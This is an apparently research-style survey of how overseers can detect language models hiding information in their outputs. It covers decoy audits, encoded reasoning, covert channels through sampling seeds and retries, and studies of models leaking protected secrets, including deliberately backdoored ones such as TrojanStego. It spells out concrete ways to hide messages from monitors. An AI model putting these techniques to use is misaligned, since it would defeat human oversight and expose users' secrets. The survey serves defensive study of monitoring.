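Anwar and colleagues addressed the problem of open influence directly in one experiment. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised it for naming the nationality. The loan decisions in the data depended on nationality. Given the summaries, the trained model and the untrained original both predicted about 88 per cent of the decisions. There was no positive gap between the two models because any capable reader could pick up the tone.

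*NEST*, an online post about hidden reasoning, reaches the same verdict on an earlier version of this experiment. It calls such writing "dog-whistling" and does not count it as steganography, since all the words are legible. It differs from Anwar's measure on codewords, which it classes as ciphered reasoning, where nobody conceals that there is a code. Anwar's measure gives codewords a gap of up to 0.92. Rot13 text gets the maximum, although a human reviewer would notice it immediately. The gap therefore shows whether text has content that only some readers can use, which an overseer wants to know, but not whether the text looks innocent.

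### What the gap needs

The overseer can measure the gap without an honest reference distribution or access to the model's probabilities, but he needs a task with known answers, and the hidden content has to matter for that task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some payload produces no gap on any of them. For example, an overseer who tests only for backdoors in code will miss a hidden date on which several copies of the model are to act together.

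The overseer also has to reproduce the conditions in which the receiver will use the message. Suppose the correct answer Y is one bit, W is a fair coin flip that the receiver will learn only after deployment, and the text contains an encrypted copy of Y ⊕ W, which is 1 if the two bits differ. During the audit, a receiver who decrypts the message learns nothing about Y, so the gap is zero. Once he knows W in deployment, he can compute Y exactly, and the gap becomes positive.

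The sentinel must be as good as the receiver at ordinary reading. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden message, only a noisy measurement of a bit. A receiver who applies the right threshold is correct 69 per cent of the time, while a sentinel that always gives the same answer is correct half the time. The 19-point gap is due entirely to the sentinel's lack of skill.

A dishonest receiver could also close the gap on purpose by ignoring hidden content during the audit, which lowers I<sub>receiver</sub>. A decoy audit is less vulnerable to this, because a model that recognises a decoy still can't reduce the average divergence below the information its responses carry. But that guarantee covers only payloads the overseer can replace, and whether it can replace a payload depends heavily on the payload's source.

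### An irrelevant secret in the context

Suppose an agent logs in to a supplier's website with a password and then writes a public product description. An honest model would write the same description whatever the password was. That is all the overseer needs to know about honest behavior in this case, so it doesn't need a sample of honest text to show how the description would be phrased.

If the capacity bound is low enough, the overseer also doesn't need to decide whether the model meant to leak information, because the bound covers accidental as well as deliberate influence.

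This reply covers every input that somebody has marked as irrelevant to the output, but a secret that nobody thought to mark gets no decoy. An overseer who is confident that an input is irrelevant could more simply remove it from the context before the model writes. The audit is most useful when a model needs a secret at one step and should ignore it at the next, and removing it in between would be impractical.

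### Content the task needs

If a model summarises a contract, replacing the contract should change almost everything in the summary. Suppose the divergence for an honest summary of 300 tokens averages 2 bits per token, or 600 bits in total. A hidden message of 20 bits would raise the total by about 3 per cent, to 620 bits, and the overseer has no way to know that the contract alone accounts for 600 of them.

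The best reply is to make a narrower claim, that the text depends on information it should not reflect. For example, a summary of a loan application might be allowed to reflect income and expenses but not nationality. The overseer can replace the nationality, along with anything else in the application that reveals it, and keep the rest. Any systematic shift in the summary is then improper, whether the model hid the nationality in the text or expressed it openly through tone.

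Such a test should reach codes that survive rewriting. Anwar and colleagues trained models to encode nationality in loan summaries in six ways:

- capital or lower-case headings
- numbered or dashed lists
- "employment" or "job"
- active or passive sentences
- a neutral summary or one with invented risk categories
- favourable or unfavourable readings of the same facts

Each code makes the probability of some token depend on nationality, so a nationality decoy should expose all six. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues argue in *Hand and Brain* that a payload can lie in what a model decides to do, such as which algorithm it implements, as well as in its wording.

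The steganographic gap also identified all six codes. Models trained to decode them predicted every loan decision, while the sentinel predicted 48 to 74 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on ordinary summaries. Part of the gap for the heading code arose because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the layout. When it first rewrote the summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent. In the earlier experiment with tone, however, neither model could name the nationality from the summary, so the gap on that question was zero. Training had still rewarded the model writing the summary for making it depend on nationality, and a decoy could have tested directly whether it did.

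Some inputs are relevant but still confidential. A summary might be allowed to reveal whether an applicant's income exceeds his expenses, but not the income itself. The overseer can then choose decoys that leave the permitted part unchanged. If the applicant earns £52,000 and spends £31,000, a decoy income of £47,000 gives the same verdict. Let D be the application and f(D) the part the output may reveal. Applying the golden formula separately to each value of f(D) gives

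I(D;X | f(D)) ≤ average of D(P<sub>d</sub> ‖ P<sub>d′</sub>) over applications d and decoys d′ with f(d) = f(d′)

Here X is the response, and the left side is the information it gives about the application beyond what it is allowed to reveal. The overseer must choose each decoy without regard to the real application, except that f has to match.

This works when f is simple, as with a verdict of accept or reject, but nobody can write down f for "a good summary of this contract". The sceptics are right about such tasks. The overseer can audit the parts of a document that should have no influence, but he has no baseline for the rest. An encoded copy of a fact that the summary states openly does little harm, since every reader already has the fact. The unprotected cases are those where a fact should influence the summary but not be revealed in it, and nobody can say exactly how much influence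 is right.

### Knowledge and aims in the weights

A model may have learned during training that a certain phrase marks a safety test, and may hide hints about it in its answers for later copies to find. This knowledge is in the model's weights, so the context contains nothing to replace with a decoy. The weights are the same in the real context and every counterfactual one, so the hints affect both output distributions equally. A decoy audit would therefore find no divergence caused by the hints, however much the model reveals.

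The overseer needs a different model for comparison, which can be a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. The checkpoint supplies Q, the comparison distribution in the golden formula. The payload now varies across the models that training might have produced. The average divergence of those models from the checkpoint is an upper bound on how much information the responses carry about the payload. The overseer has only one of those models, so he can get only one term of the average.

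That term also includes everything else the model has learned since, which was Westphal's objection to comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. Suppose harmless training has shifted the model's distributions by an average of 0.05 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 50 bits, so the comparison would allow for a hidden message of nearly 50 bits even though the model hides nothing. Comparing checkpoints is therefore mainly useful after a small, narrow update, such as a fine-tune on one company's product manuals, where a large shift in unrelated answers would look odd. The comparison also can't detect a payload that the earlier checkpoint already had.

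For a known fact, a developer could in principle do better by training two copies of the model, one on records with a customer's real telephone number and one on the same records with a decoy number. The differences between the copies would then come mostly from the number, though random variation in training would also contribute. This extends the decoy method to the weights, but it requires a second training run and someone who knows which records contain the fact. If an aim arose during training, no such record contains it and nobody knows what to replace it with. The overseer can then at best detect that something has changed, and cannot measure how much the model is hiding.

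### The model's own reasoning

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, used "encoded reasoning" to mean hiding relevant intermediate reasoning steps in generated text. For a decoy audit, the reasoning is a problem even when it isn't encoded.

Suppose the prompt contains the PIN 4071, and the model writes in its private reasoning, "The PIN is 4071, and I must not reveal it." It then reads the digits from the reasoning and hides them in its public answer. The overseer replaces the PIN in the prompt and keeps the finished text, including the reasoning. The probabilities in the answer don't change, because the model can still read the real digits in the reasoning.

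The chain rule shows where the information went:

total divergence = divergence over the reasoning + average divergence over the answer, given the reasoning

A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, which count toward the first term, where the model first wrote the digits. The limit is still valid if the overseer includes the reasoning in the total. But an honest model may also mention the PIN in its reasoning, for example to remind itself to keep it secret. The first term is then at least 13.3 bits and the second is zero whether or not the digits reach the answer, so the total allows for a complete leak in both cases.

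He could replace the PIN in the reasoning as well as in the prompt. This works if the PIN appears there openly, but he can't replace an encoded copy he hasn't found. He could instead replace the original reasoning with new reasoning generated from the counterfactual context, much as Lorup swapped one private reasoning text for another. He then compares the probabilities of the same answer after the old reasoning and after the new. The KL divergence, averaged over many such pairs, is an upper limit on what a receiver can learn from the answer alone, because averaging distributions before comparing them can't increase the divergence.

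This limit will usually be far too high, because two honest attempts at the same problem take different routes and lead to different wording. The overseer can estimate this effect by comparing two reasoning texts generated with the same PIN. If texts generated with different PINs diverge more than this baseline, that would suggest that the PIN matters, but the excess is only an indication, no longer an upper limit.

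Some payloads first arise in the reasoning. A model might conclude halfway through that it is being tested and hide that conclusion in its answer. The overseer then has to test the reasoning tokens by changing them and observing the text that follows.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, used a test of this kind. They trained models to answer an ordinary question while working on a hidden task, such as keeping a running total, and to record each intermediate result in the formatting of the answer. They then corrupted one recorded result and let the model continue. If later results followed the error, the model was using the recorded results in its calculation, but if they returned to the correct values, it was calculating internally and only recording the results in the text.

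No successful model recovered the correct values beyond the first three or four results. Several carried the error forward, and two others produced values that fitted neither the correct nor the corrupted version. Schulz and colleagues consider this good evidence that the models used the text, but not conclusive evidence, because the corruption puts a model in a situation that did not occur in its training.

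An overseer could apply the same idea to a suspicious chain of thought by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list or the names of variables in a program, and checking whether the answer's probabilities shift. Schulz and colleagues knew the encoding they were corrupting, but an overseer who didn't know it would have to try many details, and a model that recorded each result several times could still recover it after any single change.

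Current models aren't very good at this kind of reasoning. In tests of several models from 2025, *NEST* found no case among 83 in which a model solved a mathematical or maze problem while hiding its working in the first letters of words or sentences. On a simpler counting task, Claude Opus 4.5 encoded 54 per cent of the shorter sequences perfectly and none of the longer ones. Schulz and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models. With reinforcement learning, a Qwen model learned to hide given numbers with almost perfect accuracy in about 100 steps, but when it also had to compute the numbers, it reached only 69 per cent after 760 steps. Supervised training on correct examples succeeded more often, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as training to hide given numbers, and some models never learned the skill.

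The exception was a packing problem in which the model lists several ways to fill a bag. It can try any items first, so it can use those choices to encode a number without interfering with the answer. GPT-5.5 learned to do this from instructions and examples alone and solved 92 per cent of the hidden tasks, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer without writing anything. The Qwen model reached 100 per cent encoding accuracy in about 20 steps. A larger Qwen model learned to use the code even when Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final result.

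This weakness helps an overseer who uses decoys. To keep an encoded PIN from showing up in an audit of the answer, the model has to read its own coded notes, which current models find hard. If it goes back to the prompt for the PIN instead, a decoy there will expose it. The weakness doesn't help when the reasoning mentions the PIN openly, and it may not last. Schulz and colleagues tested the most advanced models only with prompts and examples, the weakest of their methods. In each setting, only the more capable model learned.

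Paraphrasing also tests the reasoning tokens, since it should destroy a code in the wording while keeping the argument. Roger and Greenblatt found that good paraphrasing limited simple schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 words) on average. Codes that use meaning are harder to destroy. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, encoded information in patterns of reasoning behaviour instead of words, and their code survived a strong paraphraser better than keyword codes did. A paraphraser designed with knowledge of the strategy blocked much of the hidden information.

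According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic is the only leading AI company that has publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. In the test, one copy of a base model learns from reasoning that the model wrote after reinforcement learning, and a second copy learns from paraphrases of that reasoning. If the copy trained on the original reasoning performs better, hidden content may have helped it.

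Anwar and colleagues tried the paraphrasing step on their six nationality codes. After a mild paraphrase, the trained decoders were still 84 to 100 per cent accurate on five of them, where chance is 50 per cent. An aggressive paraphrase disrupted the codes hidden in formatting and wording, but accuracy on the two hidden in meaning was still 95 and 100 per cent. It also damaged the content of 16 per cent of the summaries, in one case turning annual expenses into monthly ones. If the two copies in Anthropic's test perform equally well, there may be no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrase. If the second copy does worse, the paraphrase may have removed a code or only damaged the argument. Anwar and colleagues planted their six codes deliberately, and they accept that codes arising in ordinary training might be easier to destroy.

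## Whether the overseer really controls the randomness

The limits on hidden capacity hold only if the overseer picks the random numbers, the numbers are independent of the payload, and the receiver doesn't have them. If one of these conditions fails, the overseer may not notice, because the tokens can still match the logged seed and the model's probabilities can look normal.

Even an overseer who sets the seed relies on other people's software to turn it into random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, write that machine-learning systems leave random number generation to the compiler, the cloud provider or some other part of the toolchain, and that the NSA once put backdoors in random number generators to break cryptography. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, warn that generators vary between software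 frameworks and types of hardware, and that this variation and a lack of statistical checks make covert attacks possible. For example, a tampered generator could compute its numbers from the payload instead of the seed. A replay check would catch this if the overseer recomputed the numbers with a separate, trusted copy of the generator.

### A message in the seed

If a compromised server can pick the seed for each response, it can encrypt a 32-bit payload, use the result as the seed and then sample honestly. The receiver, who knows the model and the prompt, tries every possible seed until he finds the one that produces the text, then decrypts it. The encrypted payload looks like any other random seed, so the text has its usual distribution. A decoy audit doesn't detect this because the model computes its usual probabilities, and a replay check doesn't because every token matches the logged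 seed.

*Steganography Without Modification* demonstrates this channel with llama.cpp, a common program for running open models, which samples with the line from 0 to 1. Each candidate seed gives a number for every position, and a seed is ruled out if any of its numbers falls outside the stretch for the token that appeared. If the first token is "Tuesday", with a stretch from 0.5 to 0.75, that rules out three quarters of the seeds. About 25 choices like the one between the four days would usually leave only the right seed out of 4.3 billion. Real text requires more tokens, because a nearly certain token rules out hardly any seeds.

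The tests covered six models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 125 responses from each, up to 500 tokens long. The search found the right seed for 84.5 per cent of the responses. The rate was 97.3 per cent for English news but only 56.7 per cent for program code, which is full of predictable brackets and keywords. For the best combinations of model and subject, accuracy reached 100 per cent within about 300 tokens. A successful search took 34 seconds on average on one graphics processor. More than a third of the failed searches hit the 100-second time limit, so a longer limit would raise the success rate somewhat.

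At 32 bits per response, sending a terabyte of weights would take 250 billion responses, but sending a 128-bit encryption key would take only four. A longer seed doesn't close the channel if the server still picks it. With 128-bit seeds, the server and the receiver can derive 96 of the bits from a shared key and use the other 32 for the message. The receiver again has only 4.3 billion candidates to try, and the seeds in the log still look random.

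Pang and Bai fit more of the message into each response by setting a new seed for every token. Their sender derives a seed for each possible next piece of the message, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11, requests a token from the model interface with each seed, and sends the one for the actual piece. The receiver has the same key, so he can make the same requests and see which pieces produce the token he received. If two pieces give the same token, he keeps both as candidates until a later token rules one out. The scheme carries about as much hidden data as schemes that need the model's probabilities. An AI agent that calls another model through such an interface could in principle use it too.

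### Recovering the overseer's seed

A seed search also works against an honest overseer. If he picks a random 32-bit seed and keeps it secret, the receiver can recover it from the text and use it to reproduce all the random numbers. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the receiver can then learn 100 bits from 1,000 tokens instead of 7.

The receiver can find the seed despite the model's shifts by testing each candidate as if Monday's probability were always 0.50. The right seed then predicts about 95 of the first 100 tokens, while a wrong one predicts about 50. The chance that any of the 4.3 billion wrong seeds predicts 95 is less than one in a trillion.

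A receiver who wants a password from the prompt doesn't have the whole prompt, so the relevant tests in *Steganography Without Modification* are those that assume the prompt is unknown. In these tests, the receiver computes the stretches with an empty prompt. The computed stretches covered about two thirds of the real ones on average, and using a prompt reconstructed by GPT-4o did no better. That coverage is enough to identify the right seed in a long text. At a temperature of 1.1, seed recovery reached perfect accuracy for 24 of the 30 combinations of model and subject, most of them by 600 to 800 tokens, and each search took about 12 seconds.

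These results depend on the sampling settings. In a smaller search at a temperature of 0.7, the method found the seed less than half the time, and at 0.1 it never did, because almost any random number then gives the same token. The unknown-prompt method also needs top-p truncation to be off, because otherwise llama.cpp skips the random draw whenever only one token is left, and the receiver loses count of the draws. Truncation is off by default at several providers, including OpenAI. The same idea worked on vLLM's sampler, although the paper gives no figures.

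A longer seed does solve this problem, because the receiver can no longer narrow down the candidates in advance. At the speed of the published search, one processor would need about 1,600 years to try every 64-bit seed. A million processors would need only 14 hours, so 64 bits leaves too little margin. For a 128-bit seed, the same million processors would need about 30 quadrillion years. This protection requires software that uses all 128 bits, and some programs accept only 32.

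The generator matters as much as the seed length, because a receiver may be able to work out a weak generator's seed or later numbers without trying every possibility. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks that need few resources on the generators that AI software uses most. It analyses Threefry and Philox, which vLLM uses, and proposes a cryptographically secure replacement. Rinberg and colleagues recommend applying a cryptographic hash function such as SHA3 to the seed together with a secret random key. Someone who finds the seed in a log then can't compute the random numbers without the key.

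### Retries, selection and user settings

A random draw is no longer fair if someone who knows the payload can reject it and draw again. Suppose a sender wants to pass four bits. He requests a response, computes a four-bit hash of it, and repeats the request until the hash matches his four bits, which takes 16 attempts on average. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn used this kind of rejection in their 2002 scheme. Each response is sampled correctly with its own random seed, so neither a replay check nor a decoy audit of the final response detects anything.

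A sender who picks one of n responses can send at most log₂ n bits through that choice, or about 10 bits with a thousand candidates. Choosing more often is much more efficient. A sender who picks from 16 versions of every sentence can send up to four bits per sentence, and Pang and Bai's sender in effect chooses again after every token.

Ordinary software offers many opportunities to choose among random samples. Some systems generate several responses and have a model select the best one (best-of-n selection), and that model may be the one under suspicion. Even a model that doesn't select the response may be able to force a retry. If its first few tokens don't fit the hidden message, it can write a malformed tool call, and the software may discard the attempt and start again with new random numbers.

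Rinberg and colleagues require a limit on retries that the overseer can audit. Yet one of their suggested responses to a failed check is to generate the answer again. A compromised server could exploit this by failing checks on purpose until it gets a suitable draw. Using the same seed for the same request would prevent this, but then retrying wouldn't fix a malformed command from the model, because the same seed would probably produce the same command again.

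The overseer can still limit the leak if he logs and audits the discarded attempts as well. The chain rule treats all the attempts as one long text, so

I(M; final response) ≤ total divergence over all n attempts + log₂ n

The last term covers someone who knows the payload and chooses among the attempts. It disappears if the choice follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the payload, such as "keep the first attempt that runs without an error".

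Changing the temperature can work like a retry. In the example with four days, a random number of 0.62 gives "Tuesday" at a temperature of 1 but "Monday" at 0.5, where Monday's stretch extends to 0.73. Anyone who can change the temperature after seeing the number can choose between the two days. At temperatures near zero, the random numbers hardly matter and the model itself determines almost every token. The overseer has to fix the temperature and the truncation before the draw and apply the same settings in the audit.

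Letting users set the seed causes a different problem. A user who doesn't know the payload can't encode it in the seed, but he may be the receiver, and he could then compute the random numbers. He could even write them into the prompt, and the KL bound fails when the model is given its random numbers in advance.

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about whether attackers can control the randomness. Their general threat model lets outside attackers set the seeds and temperature in their queries, but their trusted-randomness assumption forbids both. Their most general theorem allows for a receiver who knows the seed, but none of their limits can cover a sender who chooses the seed to suit the payload. A real deployment should follow the stricter assumption.

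### Keeping the numbers secret

A compromised server that knows the next random number can confine its changes to near-ties, where they look like numerical noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention that an isolated sampler or a commit-then-reveal protocol would keep the server from knowing the number in advance, but they don't work out either in detail.

An isolated sampler is a separate machine or protected program that holds the seed. The server sends it the next-token distribution and gets back only the chosen token. The sampler should also send the token directly to the customer-facing gateway, because otherwise the server could replace it before it reaches the customer.

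In a commit-then-reveal protocol, the server can do the sampling itself. At each position, it sends the overseer a cryptographic hash of its next-token distribution, and the overseer releases the random number only after receiving the hash. If the server changed the distribution afterwards, it would no longer match the hash. The overseer can later demand the distributions for a few random positions and compare them with his own replay.

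Rinberg and colleagues describe a similar exchange for their strictest theorem. A trusted system keeps the key that generates the random numbers, and the server must commit to each token before it receives the randomness for the next. The less demanding theorem described earlier lets the server compute the numbers itself.

Both theorems require a seed with more bits than the response can carry. For 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 8,300 bits, or one kilobyte. A much shorter seed would be enough to prevent guessing, but a server that has the seed might be able to smuggle it out in the response if it were only 128 bits long. A trusted machine can generate the long seed from a short one using a secret key, and Rinberg and colleagues expect this to add little computation compared with running the model.

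It is unclear how much of this secrecy would remain after a real break-in. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume it would survive a full compromise of the server, so they also tested the case of an intruder who knows the seed.

If the model is dishonest and the server is not, the random numbers are easier to protect during sampling, because the model normally sees only the chosen tokens. They are more likely to leak through the log. The overseer has to keep the seeds for later replays, and the receiver might be a later copy of the model that works for the same company and can read its files. Keeping the secret key on the verification server, away from the log, would reduce this risk.

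### Randomness in the text itself

The model and the receiver share some randomness whatever the overseer does, because the sampled tokens enter the model's context and the receiver reads them too. At 1.75 bits per token, 74 tokens contain about 128 bits that nobody could have predicted. The overseer sees the same tokens, but if the model and the receiver share a function that he can't work out, they can use it to turn the tokens into the key for the keyed shifts described earlier.

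Each response contains new random tokens and therefore gets a new key, so the overseer can't find a repeated pattern by comparing many responses. The key can also determine which positions carry the message, so the receiver knows where to look but the overseer has to examine the whole text.

None of this gets the model around the KL bound. Write X<sub>t</sub> for the token at position t and X<sub>&lt;t</sub> for all the tokens before it. The information in the response is then

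I(M;X) = sum over positions t of I(M; X<sub>t</sub> | X<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

The terms of the sum and the divergence that limits the sum already assume that the receiver knows the earlier tokens. To learn more than the bound allows, he would need the random number used to sample the current token, and the earlier tokens don't help him predict it if the seed is long and the generator is secure.

An agent that can run programs might recover a short seed, such as one of 32 bits, from its own first response if it also had access to its token probabilities. If the software then continued with the same sequence of random numbers, the agent would know the numbers for its next response. This is speculative, and the overseer can rule it out by using a fresh, long seed for each response.

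### What current interfaces allow

Commercial providers have been withdrawing some of the settings that would help an outside sender or receiver. The table is based on the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's two main text interfaces.

| Setting | Status | What it gives a user |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Deprecated; repeated results not guaranteed | Influence over the random numbers |
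| Temperature and top-p | Listed, but support varies by model | Control over how much the random numbers matter |
| Several responses per request | Newer models reject the setting | A choice among responses |
| Token probabilities | Up to 20 tokens per position, but support varies by model | Data for decoding a hidden message |
| Token bias | Listed, but support varies by model | Power to ban or force particular tokens |

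Reasoning models appear to be more restricted. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that these models don't support token probabilities. In another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a user says that the seed setting works only in this interface and not in the newer one, Responses. OpenAI requires Responses for GPT-6.2 models that use tools, so agents built on them probably can't set a seed, although a forum post is weak evidence.

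Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues looked at other providers in August 2026 and found that Anthropic's main interface had no setting for token probabilities and that Google had marked its setting as deprecated for Gemini 3 models. The decoders in their experiments need these probabilities, so they wouldn't work there. The researchers note that an attacker could still use a slower code that the receiver can read from the tokens alone.

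A receiver may also be able to get the probabilities elsewhere. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the receiver could train a small model to imitate the large one on a narrow range of prompts. If the receiver is a later copy of the same model, it may be able to reproduce the probabilities. With an open model, whoever runs the software sets the seed, the temperature and the number of retries, so an overseer who wants to control the randomness has to run the sampler himself.

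## How much models' outputs already depend on secrets in their context

When the overseer controls the random numbers, a secret in the context can reach the text only through the model's probabilities. If a decoy audit finds a shift, the overseer knows that the secret influenced the text, but not whether the model was trying to send a message. To judge that, the overseer needs to know how large a shift an honest model would show. Tests on commercial models suggest that this shift can be large enough for a stranger to work out the secret.

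### Reading a number that the model was told to protect

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* covers eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers put a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and told the model never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of 20 random numbers, a recipe with exact measurements or a trivia quiz. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten responses to each request. They trained small language models, called decoders, to guess the secret from the responses.

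The decoders saw only text, which the providers' systems sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers neither chose nor saw the random numbers. There was no reason for the sampling to depend on the secret, so anything the decoders learned must have come through the models' probabilities. None of the models revealed a secret in 160 direct attempts to extract one. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets learned almost nothing, so the training procedure didn't produce the results.

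With one-digit secrets, the decoders were always right for six of the eight models, 99 per cent right for Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 per cent right for GPT-5.4 nano. They made no errors on two-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the whole number 82 per cent of the time from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini Pro, where a guess would be right once in 10,000. For secrets of four or more digits, they did no better than chance on Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. Even with eight digits, they got 41 per cent of Gemini Pro's digits right, against 10 per cent by chance.

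These are best-case results, because the researchers report whichever request and decoder worked best for each model. The two-digit test was also easier than it sounds. All 63 different numbers in it had occurred in the training data, so the decoder only had to recognise numbers it had already seen. In the four-digit test, only five of the 98 numbers had occurred in the training data.

The 82 per cent for Opus required an attacker who could ask follow-up questions. The attacker guessed the first digit, requested a hundred random numbers beginning with that digit, used the reply to guess the second, and so on. With fixed requests, the decoders recovered 44 per cent of the secrets. Follow-up questions didn't help with Gemini Pro, where the figure was only 23 per cent. Someone who only reads a model's published text can't send it either kind of request.

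Lists of numbers leaked the most. Responses to open-ended and conversational requests leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. But the researchers also tried 178 requests from real users with a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the responses before decoding them. A decoder that used numerical summaries of each response's meaning still identified the secret 61 per cent of the time for Opus and 79 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For GPT-5.4, the length of the response alone was enough to identify it 41 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so these results are unlikely to be luck, even with only 80 test cases per model.

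Personal facts leak in a similar way. Opus performed everyday writing tasks with 15 randomly selected facts about a user in its context, and a trained classifier predicted from the text whether a particular fact had been there. It detected 64 per cent of the facts that were present, with false alarms for 32 per cent of those that weren't. In one case, it correctly predicted from an email about productivity at work that the context mentioned two books on adoption, although the email never discussed them. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions found 8 per cent of the facts, with 2.4 per cent false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the trained classifier found 14 per cent. All the facts came from one fictional user.

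The study also gives the leakage in bits. A random two-digit number has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After the best decoder had read the responses, 0.54 bits remained for Gemini Pro and 2.06 for Opus, so Gemini Pro's text carried at least 6.1 bits about the secret and Opus's at least 4.6. These are lower limits because a better decoder might find more. A decoy audit gives an upper limit, so the result of an accurate audit of the same Gemini responses would have to be at least 6.1 bits.

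### Why protecting a number can give it away

The researchers propose that the models leak a number by avoiding it. A model that picks two-digit numbers at random should write each of the 100 possible values 1 per cent of the time. If it never writes 47, a reader with enough lists can find the gap. The study measures this avoidance, which it calls suppression, as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often it would by chance)

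The value is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if the secret appears as often as chance would predict. Identifying the missing number could take a lot of text. A model that chose evenly among the other 99 numbers would have to write about 510 numbers on average before all 99 had appeared. Real models favour certain numbers, and a reader would notice much sooner if one of those were missing.

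Across the eight models, the rankings by suppression and leakage almost match (rank correlation 0.95), but this mostly reflects the difference between models that leak a lot and models that hardly leak. Among the three leakiest models the correlation is 0.50, but three points are too few to draw a conclusion from. Opus suppresses the secret less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaks more. Avoiding a number doesn't obviously explain how a decoder could identify it from text without digits. Suppression probably causes some of the leakage but is unlikely to cause all of it.

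Better evidence comes from a test in which the context also contained numbers of the same length that the model had not been told to protect. For four of six models, the decoder's guesses matched the protected number far more often than chance, but matched the other numbers about 1 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. Opus wrote the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini Pro never wrote it.

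The wording of the instruction matters too. The researchers trained a decoder on responses given under their standard instruction and tested it, without retraining, on responses given under four others. The table shows the percentage of digits it got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10 per cent.

| Model | Long formal policy | Strict rule, secret at the end | Standard instruction | One short line | Secret in a memory file |
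|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 47 | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 49 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, the number becomes easier to read as the instruction to protect it becomes more forceful. Gemini Pro leaks about equally under every wording, and Flash-Lite shows no steady trend. The accuracies are lower than in the main test, probably because the decoder had never seen the ten test secrets. With so few secrets and only one training run, small differences in the table mean little.

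Ordinary training can also increase the leakage. In the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think, the remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits in the base model, before it had learned to follow instructions, to 1.37 bits at the end of training. Most of the drop came from supervised training on example answers, and most of the rest from reinforcement learning.

### A shift without intent

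Several of these models would fail a decoy audit that expected no shift in their outputs, even though nobody is known to have trained any of them to leak. These shifts also aren't necessarily smaller than deliberate ones.

Suppose an honest model has to keep the number 47 secret. When it writes a list of random two-digit numbers, it gives 47 a probability of 0.1 per cent at each place and divides the rest equally among the other 99 values. If the overseer replaces 47 in the context with the decoy 83, the model avoids 83 instead, and the two distributions diverge by 0.030 bits per number. The dishonest model in the earlier example gave Monday a probability of 0.55 or 0.45 depending on a hidden digit. When the decoy reverses that digit, the divergence is 0.029 bits. An overseer could not tell from these two divergences alone which model was hiding a message.

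A shift is therefore evidence that a secret is leaking, but not that the model intends to leak it. A company that only wants to keep its customers' passwords safe may not care about intent, since an attacker can use an accidental leak just as well. But intent matters a great deal to an overseer deciding whether to trust the model with other work.

He can learn more by looking at which words' probabilities shift. In the example, the honest model changes its probabilities only for 47 and 83, while the dishonest one changes them for days of the week, which have nothing to do with the password. But the leaks in text without digits suggest that honest models also shift the probabilities of unrelated words. And a dishonest model could disguise its message as suppression, for example by avoiding the secret more strongly in some lists than in others.

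A more promising approach is to test payloads that honest models tend to ignore. If numbers that the model was not told to protect have no effect on its output, a deliberate shift that depends on one of them should stand out. The evidence that they have no effect is limited, because the researchers seem to have compared the same decoder's guesses with every number in the context, and a decoder trained to find the unprotected numbers might have done better. An overseer could test for an effect directly on an open model by replacing an unprotected number and measuring how much the model's output distribution diverges.

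### Models trained to leak

Deliberate leaks can be much cruder than the shift from 0.50 to 0.55. Another part of the leakage study used disguised instructions to make two personal-assistant agents encode a user's nine-digit Social Security number in their punctuation. Opus encoded the first digit correctly in 97 per cent of 70 trials and Gemini Pro in 89 per cent. A decoy audit should catch this easily, because a different number would produce different punctuation. Opus also wrote out the whole number openly in 69 of the 70 trials, so it would have been caught even without an audit.

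Other researchers have trained models to leak secrets without any instruction in the prompt. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a useful model that secretly encodes parts of its users' documents in its answers. To recover them, the attacker only has to read what the users publish. The trained models hid a four-letter secret as 32 bits in the first 32 tokens of a response. The best one, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, encoded all 32 bits correctly in 87 per cent of responses. For a Ministral model, a majority vote over three responses raised the rate from 78 to 97 per cent.

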